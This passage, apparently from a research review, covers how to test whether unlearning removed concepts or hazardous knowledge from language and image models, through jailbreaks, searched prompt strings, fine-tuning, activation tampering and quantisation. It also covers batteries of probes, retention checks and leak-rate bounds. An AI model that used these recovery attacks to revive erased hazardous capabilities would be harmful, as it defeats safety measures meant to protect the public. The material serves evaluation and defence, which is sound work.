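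RMU, PB&J and RR resisted rewording. Their scores rose by up to three or four points under the best rewording, but this means little because the standard error on about 1,300 questions is 1.3 points and picking the best of ten or more results favours high scores. TAR also resisted rewording but lost some general knowledge. Jang and colleagues found the same resistance and loss in the remaining three methods, GradDiff, RepNoise and a version of RMU with adversarial training. Gradient ascent showed the same pattern in image models.

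*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the model's highest accuracy on the forgotten questions across several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) as its official score. This guards against relying on one weak attack, but the same selection effect applies.

Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations at one layer. After RMU, the probes recovered no useful information at any layer. After ELM, they recovered much more when the prompt began with Hindi filler, so the filler had changed the model's internal processing as well as its replies.

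Retraining suggests that RMU does not remove knowledge, although the evidence above makes it look as if it does. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model answered 29.9% of the biology questions correctly. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it reached 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. RMU works by scrambling activations, so a classifier that reads those activations may find nothing even though most of the weights that encode the knowledge are intact. Tests of STEREO in image models disagreed in a similar way. It resisted text searches, but TINA+ often recovered the concept.

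### When the test teaches the answer

The five examples raised accuracy by 32.5 points, which means the model answered roughly 400 more questions correctly. The examples can't have contained 400 answers, but fine-tuning can improve a score without restoring any facts. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these authors. They treat the held-out questions as being about different authors from the training questions, which matters because each author has ten questions.

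Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Perhaps the wrong options share patterns of wording that a model can learn to avoid. Phi-1.5 is a negative control here, so the result means that fine-tuning on a retain set can raise the score on a forget set even when the model has no residual knowledge. It is less clear whether this explains RMU's recovery, because WMDP is a different benchmark and such patterns would not obviously bring a model back to within two points of its original score.

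A prompt found by search can also carry information. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold $100\times\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 1,500 bits. Naming the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, at two bits each, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the string might contain enough information to supply the answers. The calculation gives only an upper limit on what the string could supply, because Łucki and colleagues fitted their string on fewer than ten questions, and a search can't encode answers to questions that weren't used in it.

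Their experiment is stronger, though not decisive. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to search for a string on that copy. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the original model had never unlearned anything, so the string may have helped it use knowledge it already had. Testing such a string on questions about invented people would help distinguish the two explanations.

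Feng and colleagues conclude from these results that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They recommend that testers state how much information an attack may add, report leakage across several answer formats, and treat memorisation measures as one-sided evidence. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long text, the model almost certainly still contains that text, but failing to find such a prompt proves little.

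Their own study covers only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, but it shows how much retraining results depend on the setup. Models tended to relearn erased material from fewer examples when the new data had the same format (questions or running text) as the data used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may therefore overestimate how well it worked.

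Other studies deal differently with the risk that a test teaches the model what it had lost. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tunes the erased model on the forget set, so it has the same weakness as DreamBooth. *BLUR* (2025) uses only texts that don't contain the answers, and still finds that loosely related material can bring back some of the lost knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives the model some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. Little came back beyond the supplied facts. In another of the paper's tests, however, fine-tuning on data without the forgotten facts raised one model's score to 58%.

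*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a retrained reference model the same fine-tuning as the erased models, a control that most image studies lack. It also shows how easily the choice of optimiser can make a retraining probe fail. With stochastic gradient descent, no model recovered anything, and with Adafactor, every model became useless. Only AdamW gave results that could distinguish the methods.

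A model's accuracy before retraining also matters. A model that rises from 30% to 50% gains more than one that rises from 45% to 50%, but both reach the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods that start retraining at nearly equal accuracy. It scores them on facts left out of the retraining data.

### Traces inside the network

A tester can also look for memorised text in a model's activations, without trying to make the model produce it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a language model with only about 810,000 parameters to recite one inserted sentence, then applied five published unlearning methods. Four methods cut the probability of the sentence from 1 to about one in 10,000 or less, while the fifth, gradient ascent, didn't reduce it at all. After each of the five, a linear classifier could still pick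 out memorised text from the model's activations with 100% accuracy.

The classifier has to do more than recognise particular words. Rupa and Andy train it on several memorised texts, each paired with a similar text that the model has not memorised, and test it on a pair it has never seen. They then repeat the procedure with two sets of unmemorised texts and subtract that accuracy:

$$g = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorised vs. not}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{not vs. not}}$$

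A positive gap $g$ suggests that the activations carry a general sign of memorisation. The average gap was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. But a Pythia-70M with random weights also had a gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same texts, so more than half of the average gap can arise without memorisation. The two models differ more clearly in the last layer, where the gap was −0.04 with random weights and 0.24 after training.

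For a better control, Rupa and Andy trained a slightly different version of the small model to imitate a teacher that had never memorised the secrets. The student almost never recited them, but the classifier still reached 92% accuracy on the student's activations, compared with at most 66% on the teacher's. The student had copied the teacher's behaviour but carried a trace that the teacher didn't have.

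The largest model in these tests of published unlearning methods was Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters, and the evidence from it is weak. The classifier scored 92.9% before unlearning and 85.7% to 92.9% after four published methods. These scores match 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14, so the whole difference may be a single text. When the labels were shuffled, the best score across layers still reached 92.9% about one time in twenty. Rupa and Andy found the general sign of memorisation in models of up to seven billion parameters, but they did not test whether the published unlearning methods remove it at that size.

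The trace is also distinct from the model's ability to recite the text. When Rupa and Andy edited one layer of Pythia-70M to remove the direction that the classifier uses, the gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the text, and no token's probability fell by more than 11%. The classifier therefore detects a sign of memorisation, which may or may not accompany residual knowledge.

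A classifier test can also make erasure look successful when it isn't. Rupa and Andy's own method trains the model against the direction the classifier uses. Afterwards, a new classifier on Pythia-70M's last layer misclassified every held-out text (0% accuracy). An auditor might mistake this for complete erasure, even though reversing every prediction gives 100%. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction also raises chance scores. With only seven texts, random guessing averages about 66%, so the auditor needs a comparison with shuffled labels.

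Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure traces by their effect on an answer. They run the original model on a question from the forget set and replace its activations at one layer with those of another model. If the replacements come from the retrained reference, the log-probability of the right answer falls by some amount $d^{\text{ref}}_l$ at layer $l$. If they come from the erased model, it falls by $d^{\text{er}}_l$. The Unlearning Depth Score combines the layers where $d^{\text{ref}}_l$ exceeds 0.05:

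$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l d^{\text{ref}}_l\;\mathrm{clip}\big(d^{\text{er}}_l/d^{\text{ref}}_l,\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l d^{\text{ref}}_l}$$

Suppose the reference lowers the log-probability by 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at another, and the erased model lowers it by 0.5 and 0.8 at those layers. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and the score is (0.5 + 0.8) / (2.0 + 1.0), or 0.43. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the erased model's activations are as uninformative as the reference's.

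Lee and colleagues put the erased model's activations into the original model and use a reference model to measure what the original contributes by itself. They can do this because the reference and original models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so their internal activations remain comparable. SAE-Audit works in the opposite direction, from the original image model to the erased one.

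They also checked whether 20 different measures could tell 30 models trained on the forgotten facts from 30 trained without them. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the facts above a randomly chosen model without them, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own measure scored 0.971. ROUGE scored 0.722, so it would rank more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly. Making the questions harder by rephrasing them did not always improve the test. It raised ROUGE's score to 0.832 but lowered the score of a measure based on the answer's probability from 0.816 to 0.707.

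This comparison used one billion-parameter model and one benchmark. It was practical because TOFU's invented facts enter the model through fine-tuning, which a laboratory can repeat without those facts. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) requires the same check for language models that also process images.

### Forgetting examples or forgetting a subject

Lee and colleagues use a retrained model as the standard for successful unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean only that a model behaves approximately like one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They argue that other goals, such as refusing dangerous questions, should have their own names and tests.

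Common language-model benchmarks do not always fully compare the erased model with a reference model retrained without the material to be forgotten. TOFU makes this comparison, although some later users of the benchmark leave it out. MUSE, which has six criteria, makes it for privacy but otherwise counts a lower ROUGE score on forgotten material as better. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, and WMDP have no retrained reference. Without one, a low score is ambiguous. A model that refuses every question gets a ROUGE score of zero, while a retrained model might give partly correct answers and score higher.

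Yoon and colleagues also want tests of derived capabilities, skills that a model learned from the forget set and can use beyond it. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and must now remove their influence. Checking that the model can't repeat those solutions would miss the general skill it learned from them. The tester should also set new mathematics problems and compare the model's results with those of a reference model that never saw the solutions. If the reference does much worse, the influence remains, whereas equal results mean there is nothing left to remove.

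Yoon and colleagues answer several objections. They agree that many companies only need a model that doesn't reveal certain information, and they accept this as a legitimate goal but call it output control. Where retraining is too expensive, they would accept a stated substitute, such as the last version of the model before it was trained on the disputed data. They would also keep "unlearning" as a broad term if researchers add qualifiers and tie each one to a specific guarantee.

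The clearest rival position appeared earlier the same year in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws a similar distinction but uses the words almost the other way round. "Untraining" means removing the influence of specific examples, and "unlearning" means removing the whole concept that those examples represent. A model that untrains two pictures of circles should still recognise circles, because it saw many others. A model that unlearns circles should match one trained without any examples of circles, including those that nobody put in the forget set.

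Which data the reference leaves out matters more to a tester than the disagreement over words. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, removing one person's letters from a model is untraining, and a fact that the model also learned from newspapers may stay. Removing knowledge of weapons, or churches from an image model, is unlearning, and a fact that remains because it was also in other data counts as a failure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses this distinction to examine which of the two goals existing benchmarks measure. It tests forgotten material, closely related knowledge and general knowledge separately, so that an average doesn't hide damage to related subjects.

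### Which image probes carry over

Text and retraining probes carry over to language models most directly, while some picture-based probes have no equivalent.

| Probe of an image model | Closest probe of a language model |
|---|---|
| Synonyms and descriptions | Rewordings, translations and filler text |
| Searched strings, as in UnlearnDiffAtk | Enhanced GCG |
| Learned word outside the vocabulary | Possible, but not tested in these studies |
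| Inpainting and diffusion completion | Opening words of a memorised text, or related material in the prompt |
| Diffusion inversion | None |
| Added noise during generation | Random choice of words, a loose equivalent |
| Classifier guidance | Possible, but not tested in these studies |
| Injected directions | Changes to activations |
| Brief retraining | Brief retraining |

Context probes give the model part of what it should produce. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), for example, reports a panel of scores, including scores for attacks by paraphrase and by relearning from material in the prompt. As with inpainting, testers then need to check that the context didn't already contain the correct answer. The first words of a licence text reveal much less of the rest than the edges of a Van Gogh painting do.

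Language models have no equivalent of diffusion inversion because they don't start from a noise array as large as their output. So the false positives that TINA produced with an untrained network can't arise in the same form. The closest risk comes from a long prompt found by search, and it is easier to calculate how much information such a prompt can hold.

Random sampling in a language model is only loosely similar to added noise, because it affects only the choice of the next word, although that word then influences everything after it.

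Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, is a language-model probe with no counterpart among the image probes covered so far. Many users quantise models to save memory. Rupa and Andy cite work in which this alone brought back content that unlearning had apparently removed. Rounding supplies no facts, so such a recovery is good evidence of residual knowledge. Failure to recover the content is weaker evidence of removal, since rounding can also impair the model's writing, as Lee and colleagues found when it lowered ROUGE scores. Running the same probe on an erased image model would take little compute.

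## How should several tests be combined?

A battery is a set of probes that reach a model by different routes and whose results the tester reports together. Adding probes doesn't always improve the answer. Probes that share a blind spot can all miss the same residual knowledge, and each added probe raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A tester can limit both errors, mostly through decisions made before generating any images.

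### State the claim and the access

A test can refute the claim that "people who can only type prompts on our website will almost never get a recognisable church", whereas "this model no longer draws churches" is too vague to test. The first claim specifies what access an adversary has, which determines which routes to the concept matter.

| What an outsider can do | Probes to include |
|---|---|
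| Type prompts | Descriptions, synonyms and searched strings |
| Upload pictures for editing | Also inpainting, and starting noises prepared on a public model |
| Choose the sampler | Also ordinary random samplers |
| Fine-tune the model through the company's service | Also brief retraining |
| Download the weights | All of these, plus learned words, inversion on the erased model and steering |

The second row is easy to overlook. Weng and colleagues point out that image-editing software often uses inversion. A company that lets users edit their own pictures may therefore make the picture route available even if it keeps its weights secret.

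The tester must also decide whether the claim concerns access or residual knowledge, because the same picture can disprove one claim without disproving the other. If someone with the weights gets a church by learning a new word, the claim that nobody with the weights can get one is false, even if the information came from the word. The picture is evidence of residual knowledge only if the word couldn't have supplied the church. With retraining, a developer can reasonably claim only that relearning churches takes about as long as learning a comparable new subject.

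### Choose probes that fail for different reasons

Suppose a model still has a concept after an attempt to erase it, and each of three probes has a 30% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, all three probes miss the concept in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of cases. If the misses are fully correlated, all three probes fail on the same models, so together they still miss the concept in 30% of cases.

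Real probes lie somewhere in between. In a simple model, $n$ probes share one outcome with probability $\rho$ and otherwise act independently. If each misses with probability $m$, then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = \rho\,m + (1-\rho)\,m^{n}$$

Here $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two probes. With $m = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, three probes all miss in 16% of cases and six all miss in 15%. Doubling the number of probes barely helps because this joint miss rate can't fall below $\rho m$. With $\rho = 0.2$, three probes all miss in only 8% of cases, so replacing similar probes with different ones helps far more than adding similar ones.

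This is why a combined test should include at least one probe for each route the claim covers: text, pictures, steering and, if the weights are public, retraining. If two text probes are feasible, one should search for real tokens and the other learn a new vector.

### Is a large battery worth the effort?

The best evidence against large batteries of tests comes from language models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights, for instance by fine-tuning. For each model and attack, the researchers measured the rise in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

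They then applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few combined scores that account for most of the variation in a table. Three scores explained 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three scores would have explained about 27%. Most of the information the 11 attacks provided about these models could therefore have come from far fewer attacks.

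The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 65 models, 64 are snapshots from eight training runs, one for each unlearning method, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. The analysis also gives more weight to attacks that produce large gains, because the researchers centred the scores without rescaling them. An attack that usually fails but breaks one particular method adds little variation to the scores, yet it determines whether that method passes. The Hindi filler text that undid ELM but barely affected RMU is one such attack. Three dimensions may therefore describe how models differ in general but miss the attack that breaks a particular model.

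The groupings are more useful for choosing probes. Attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed on the same models, so a second prompt search of the same type usually adds little. But a technique's name doesn't reliably predict which models it will succeed on. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text behaved like prompt attacks that don't use gradients, while attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers differed a good deal even from one another. A tester who has the resources for a pilot study should run many probes on a varied set of erased models, group those that succeed on the same models, and keep the strongest from each group.

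Mixing attacks from different groups also improved predictions. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. The best sets of four usually drew on several families. For image probes, the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method that Shi and colleagues tested would be enough for a similar analysis.

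Fine-tuning tests can be informative even for a company that keeps its weights secret. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so if fine-tuning fails to recover the concept, prompts will probably fail too. But a model that resists prompts may not resist tampering. With representation rerouting (RR), the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, while tampering raised it to 66%. The higher figure is a sensible warning for anyone planning to publish the weights, but it greatly overstates what users can do with prompts alone.

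### Fix budgets and thresholds in advance

A probe's score depends on how hard the tester tries. In Shi and colleagues' tests, for example, keeping the best of 24 images raised the noise-based probe's recovery rate from 4% to 39%. Both figures are correct, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can make the same model look safe or unsafe.

Each test should give the attack as much compute as the adversary in the claim would have. UnlearnDiffAtk took about 400 gradient calculations, or 46 seconds, per image in the same study, and Concept Inversion took about 1.1 hours of training per combination on a data-centre graphics card. Someone who has downloaded the weights can easily run both.

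The tester should also write down the prompts, the random seeds, the detector's cut-off and the recovery rate that will count as failure. If a probe needs tuning, the tester should tune it on separate images, though this can still lead to a bad choice. Shi and colleagues once changed how they calculated the cat direction because the new version did better by one image on their validation scenes. On the test scenes, the new version produced cats in 1 of 40 images, compared with 4 of 40 for the old one, and they changed it back. They later required a paired statistical test before adopting any change.

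### Allow for false alarms

Suppose each probe has a 5% chance of reporting a recovery from a model that has lost the concept. With six independent probes, the chance of at least one false report is

$$1-0.95^{6} \approx 26\%$$

Six probes on each of 13 concepts make 78 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 98%. Almost every model will therefore fail a large battery with loose thresholds, even if the concepts have been perfectly erased.

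To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the tester can lower each probe's rate to about 0.85%, but this will miss some real recoveries. The tester can instead repeat any probe that raises an alarm, using fresh seeds and more images. If the errors are random, a probe with a 5% error rate will raise two false alarms in a row 0.25% of the time, and the chance that at least one probe in a battery of six does so is about 1.5%. Repetition doesn't help if the detector consistently misclassifies barns as churches.

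Correlation between probes can make a false alarm look strongly confirmed. If all six probes use the same faulty detector, the overall false-alarm rate may stay near 5%, but when a false alarm occurs, it will show up in several probes at once because they share the detector's error.

Each probe therefore needs its own negative control, run with the same budget and the same selection of best images. The final score should also come from a detector that the probe did not use for optimisation or selection. Shi and colleagues found that a CLIP-based detector scored completely black images from the noise-based probe above its threshold, so they began giving a score of zero to any image with almost no variation in brightness. Human raters are too slow to score every test, but they can check the few results on which the verdict depends.

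### Report every result and the worst case

For each concept, a battery of tests should report the recovery rate $r_i$ of each probe $i$ and the largest of these rates, $\max_i r_i$. The largest rate matters because adversaries try several probes, then share and reuse the one that works, rather than picking one at random. A claim that nobody with a certain kind of access can make the model generate a church is therefore false if people with that access have the resources to run even one probe that reliably produces churches.

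Averaging the results can hide a successful probe. If one probe succeeds 90% of the time and five always fail, the average is 15%. Adding four more useless probes lowers it to 9% without making the model any safer. An average is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will come across the concept by accident, but the tester should then weight each prompt by how often people type it.

The worst-case recovery rate cannot fall as probes are added, so a developer who runs 12 probes will tend to report a higher figure than one who runs three. Two erasure methods are therefore comparable only if they are tested with the same probes and the same budget. The largest of several noisy measurements also tends to be too high. If ten probes each have a true recovery rate of 10% and the tester generates 40 images with each, the highest observed rate will average about 18%. Measuring the most successful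 probe's rate again on new images removes this bias.

### Withhold some probes from developers

Developers who know which probes a battery contains can train against them, as AdvUnlearn did with text searches. Low scores are then weaker evidence that the model has lost the concept. Choosing whichever version of a model scores best on a public battery has a similar effect, even if the developer isn't trying to cheat.

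Che and colleagues show how to check whether conclusions hold for unfamiliar attacks. Some of the researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, had private prompt attacks that most of their co-authors couldn't see. The public fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the public prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the private ones on 60. The correlations between tampering and prompt attacks were also weaker for the private prompt attacks. Conclusions from the public attacks mostly held for the private ones, but somewhat less reliably.

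The withheld part of a battery should include a different route to the concept as well as new prompts. New strings found by search would probably not have exposed AdvUnlearn's weakness to learned words. Withholding some concepts also helps, because it tests whether the erasure method works on concepts it wasn't tuned for.

Keeping the probes secret makes the result harder for others to check. The tester can publish them after the verdict and replace them for the next round, so each probe lasts only one round. Limiting how often a developer may submit a model also matters, because the developer can gradually learn from repeated scores what the hidden tests measure.

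### Test what should survive

A model that draws nothing recognisable would pass every probe, so the battery also needs retention tests, which check whether the model still has every ability it was supposed to keep.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which developers had tried to remove nudity. They focused on composition, meaning the ability to combine objects, colours, positions and numbers as a prompt specifies. For example, given the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog", which has nothing to do with nudity, some of these models leave out one of the objects or put the colour on the wrong one.

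They used two composition benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. They also took 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity and had ChatGPT rewrite them to remove it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They then used a network that answers questions about images to check whether the pictures matched the rewritten prompts. The table shows selected results. The three middle columns give the change from the original model. FID measures general image quality, and lower is better.

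| Model | Prompts without nudity in the image | Composition, average | Two objects together | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | – | – | – | 17.9 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | −2% | −15% | 18.3 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5% | not tested | −12% | 17.8 |
| Receler | 95% | −7% | −27% | −4% | 18.2 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | −24% | −2% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −11% | −32% | −9% | 18.0 |
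| SPM | 59% | 0% | −8% | −3% | 18.0 |
| ADV (adversarial training) | 100% | −37% | −43% | −65% | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | −99% | −93% | 73.1 |

FID detects the collapse of EraseDiff but almost entirely misses the damage to ADV. ADV's score is within a point of the original model's, although its pictures match the rewritten prompts far less well. Many developers report only FID, so they can overlook a model whose pictures look good but don't show what the prompt describes.

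Asking a model to draw one object is also a poor test of retention. ESD loses only 2% of its score on single objects, but 32% when the prompt asks for two. The average over composition categories can mislead too. UCE's average rises slightly, but this combines a 16% improvement on shapes with a 22% loss on the positions of objects.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure consistently damages composition. The most aggressive methods clearly fit this pattern, but their results include an exception, ACE, which removes nudity from 99.5% of the images with no average loss on T2I-CompBench++. However, they measured removal only with ordinary prompts, and ACE might do worse when tested with a learned word or an inverted picture. Some of the relative losses are also calculated from very low scores. In GenEval's position test, the original model scores only 0.033 out of 1, so UCE's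 39% loss is a fall to 0.020.

Neighbouring concepts need their own tests, because damage tends to be worst close to the target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests neighbouring concepts and checks whether attributes such as colour and material spread to other objects. It also tests narrower versions of the target, such as "red car" after erasing "car". Even when the researchers erased a whole family of terms for couches or teddy bears, the edited models still drew couch-like and bear-like objects. The benchmark covers only objects and leaves out methods based on fine-tuning.

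It is tempting to combine removal and retention in one number. Che and colleagues do this with an unlearning score. If $A$ is accuracy on the hazardous questions, $U$ is general ability, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the erased one, then

$$S=\frac{\big[A(M)-A(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{A(M)-0.25}$$

where 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. For RR, $A$ falls from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ from about 0.65 to 0.64, which gives $S = (0.44-0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96 out of 1. This is the best score of the eight methods, but it uses accuracy before any attack, and tampering brings that accuracy back to 0.66. TAR held out best against tampering, which raised accuracy to only 0.36, but it scores 0.09 because the model could barely write fluent text. Reporting the three quantities separately (removal, worst-case recovery and retention) shows what is wrong with each model, and a minimum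 level of retention, set in advance, keeps a broken model from passing.

### A worked example: ESD-x

Shi and colleagues published enough results for a worked example of judging ESD-x, the version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers. Suppose its developer plans to release the weights of three models, with cats, nudity and Van Gogh's style erased respectively, and claims that nobody who downloads them can easily bring the concepts back.

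The table covers only prompts and seeds for which the erased model did not show the concept by itself. All the probes used the same detector for a given concept. The retraining probe fine-tuned the attention layers for 200 steps, with the original model as a guide.

| Test | Route | Cat | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | – | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Text | 95% | 88% | 0% |
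| Concept Inversion | Text | 68% | 24% | 100% |
| TINA | Picture | not run | 100% | 75% |
| Added noise, best of 24 | Steering | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| SAE-Audit | Steering | 53% | 41% | 0% |
| Brief retraining | Retraining | 89% | 76% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 16 to 40 test cases, so differences of ten points mean little. The SAE-Audit figures are lower than those quoted earlier because they come from a single rule for choosing layers rather than the better of two.

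In the Van Gogh column, running only UnlearnDiffAtk, added noise and SAE-Audit would give three zeros from two routes and miss the worst case of 100%. The average of all six probes is 46%, which is not representative of any of them. The zero for UnlearnDiffAtk may partly reflect the detector's very strict cut-off for Van Gogh's style, since Zhang and colleagues recovered it from another ESD model in 32% of cases.

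These results settle the claim about access, but residual knowledge must be judged separately for each concept. Added noise contains no picture of a cat, so the 100% for cats is strong evidence unless the detector often gave false alarms. That is unlikely, because the same procedure and detector found cats in only 8% of cases with a UCE model, although the two models' images may differ. For nudity, the 82% is far above the 20% found with ESD-u. For Van Gogh, every probe that succeeded had been given information about the style. Concept Inversion learned from 25 reference images, the original model guided the retraining, and TINA recovers Van Gogh pictures even from an untrained network.

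To test retention, Shi and colleagues gave the model without cats 40 prompts for dogs and 40 for trucks. The original model could draw all 80, while the model without cats drew 32 of the dogs and all 40 trucks. Lu and colleagues found a moderate loss on unrelated concepts in their own ESD-x models. The composition results above may apply less directly, because Komaei Koma and colleagues list the method only as ESD, without specifying a variant.

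A written verdict could read as follows:

> The claim is false for all three models. Someone with the weights can recover each erased concept in 100% of the tested cases without changing the weights: cats by adding noise and keeping the best of 24 images, nudity by inverting a picture, and Van Gogh's style with a learned word. The first model very probably still has knowledge of cats, and the second probably still has knowledge of nudity. We can't tell from these tests whether the third still has knowledge of Van Gogh's style, because each successful probe supplied information about it. Learning words for unfamiliar styles under the same settings would help to decide this. Erasing cats left trucks intact, but the model lost a fifth of its dogs. The set of tests lacks a picture probe for cats, a test of neighbouring styles for Van Gogh and any withheld probe. Filling these gaps could reveal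 further failures, but the claim would still be false.

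## Can anyone certify that a concept is gone?

The three ESD-x models in the worked example were easy to judge because at least one probe recovered each erased concept. A model that passed every probe would be much harder to judge. One generated picture of a church can show that the concept remains, but failed attempts to produce one tell us only about the inputs that someone tried.

Testers can only ever try a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of five tokens. Running them all at a billion per second would take about nine million years. Each prompt can also be run with any random starting noise.

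A failed search is still evidence if it would probably have succeeded on a model that had kept the concept. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that churches remain or are gone, and uses a battery that misses a remaining concept 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that churches remain is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.15}{0.5\times0.15+0.5\times1}\approx 13\%$$

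The true miss rate may be higher than 15%, because testers can estimate it only on models from which some probe eventually recovered the concept. The estimate leaves out concepts that survive in a form no known probe can reach.

### Why zero is the wrong standard

A developer might hope to certify that the probability of a church is exactly zero. The proof sketch that Lu and colleagues give for their noise-based probe implies that an erased model can't meet this standard when sampling adds random noise. They describe generation as a continuous process:

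$$dz = f_\theta(z,t)\,dt+\eta\,dW_t$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the direction in which the erased model moves the latent, and $dW_t$ is a small random kick scaled by $\eta$. Lu and colleagues assume that without the kicks the latent never enters the region of half-finished pictures that lead to churches. The kicks give it a positive chance of entering, by the Stroock–Varadhan support theorem.

The sketch also assumes that the model keeps some residual knowledge, which is what a test is supposed to establish, but the conclusion doesn't need this assumption. If the last sampling step adds noise, the final latent has the form

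$$z_0 = m_\theta(z_1)+s\,\epsilon$$

where $m_\theta$ is whatever the network computes, $s$ is the size of the noise and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian. A Gaussian variable has some chance of landing in any region with non-zero volume, including the latents that decode to a church. This is true for any weights $\theta$, so an untrained network also has a positive probability of producing almost any image.

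That probability can be extremely small. With noise of standard deviation 1, the chance of hitting one particular picture of a church in one step is at most about $10^{-18{,}000}$, even if each of the latent's 16,384 numbers can be off by 0.1.

The premise about sampling without added noise is also doubtful, because Lu and colleagues still found the erased concept in a few images when they ran their usual check, which adds no noise.

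Under noisy sampling, every model has some chance of generating a church, even one with no churches in its training data, so no model could meet a standard of zero probability. A usable certificate has to set a limit above zero for that probability and specify how the tester sampled the model.

### What random sampling can certify

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measured leak rates this way for erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The leak rate is the share of outputs in which a detector finds the concept, under a stated way of sampling. Zhu generated 1,500 images from each model with random seeds and deterministic sampling. For nudity, the prompts were four explicit phrases, such as "a naked man", and NudeNet scored the images. For objects, an image counted as a leak if ResNet-50 ranked the object among its five most likely labels.

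If the detector flags $k$ of $n$ images, an exact Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of leak rates that are reasonably compatible with that count. For 95% confidence, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ satisfy

$$P(X\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025, \qquad P(X\le k\mid p_U)=0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of flagged images in $n$ independent draws. The interval remains valid when $k$ is very small, unlike the common approximation based on a bell curve. For UCE and nudity, Zhu found a leak rate of 16.4%, with an interval from 14.6% to 18.4%.

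When $k=0$, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves $(1-p_U)^n=0.025$. For 1,500 images that gives 0.25%. A tester who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error on that side, so that $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$ and

$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

RECE's golf-ball model produced 1,500 images with no golf balls detected, which puts the upper limit on its leak rate at 0.2%. At that rate, a million images from the same prompts would still include about 2,000 golf balls. To certify a rate below one in a million, a tester would need about three million images with no detections.

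The limit applies to the average over the stated prompts. With four prompts and 1,500 images, each prompt gets about 375, so if none of a prompt's images show the concept, the limit for that prompt is a looser 0.8%. A limit measured with deterministic sampling also doesn't apply to random samplers, which brought erased concepts back far more often in Lu and colleagues' tests.

Nor does a low leak rate protect against an attacker, who searches for inputs instead of drawing them at random.

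### How the prompts and detector change the result

Zhu repeated the nudity test with 931 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures without explicitly asking for them. The last two columns, calculated from Zhu's figures, show each rate divided by the original model's rate on the same prompts.

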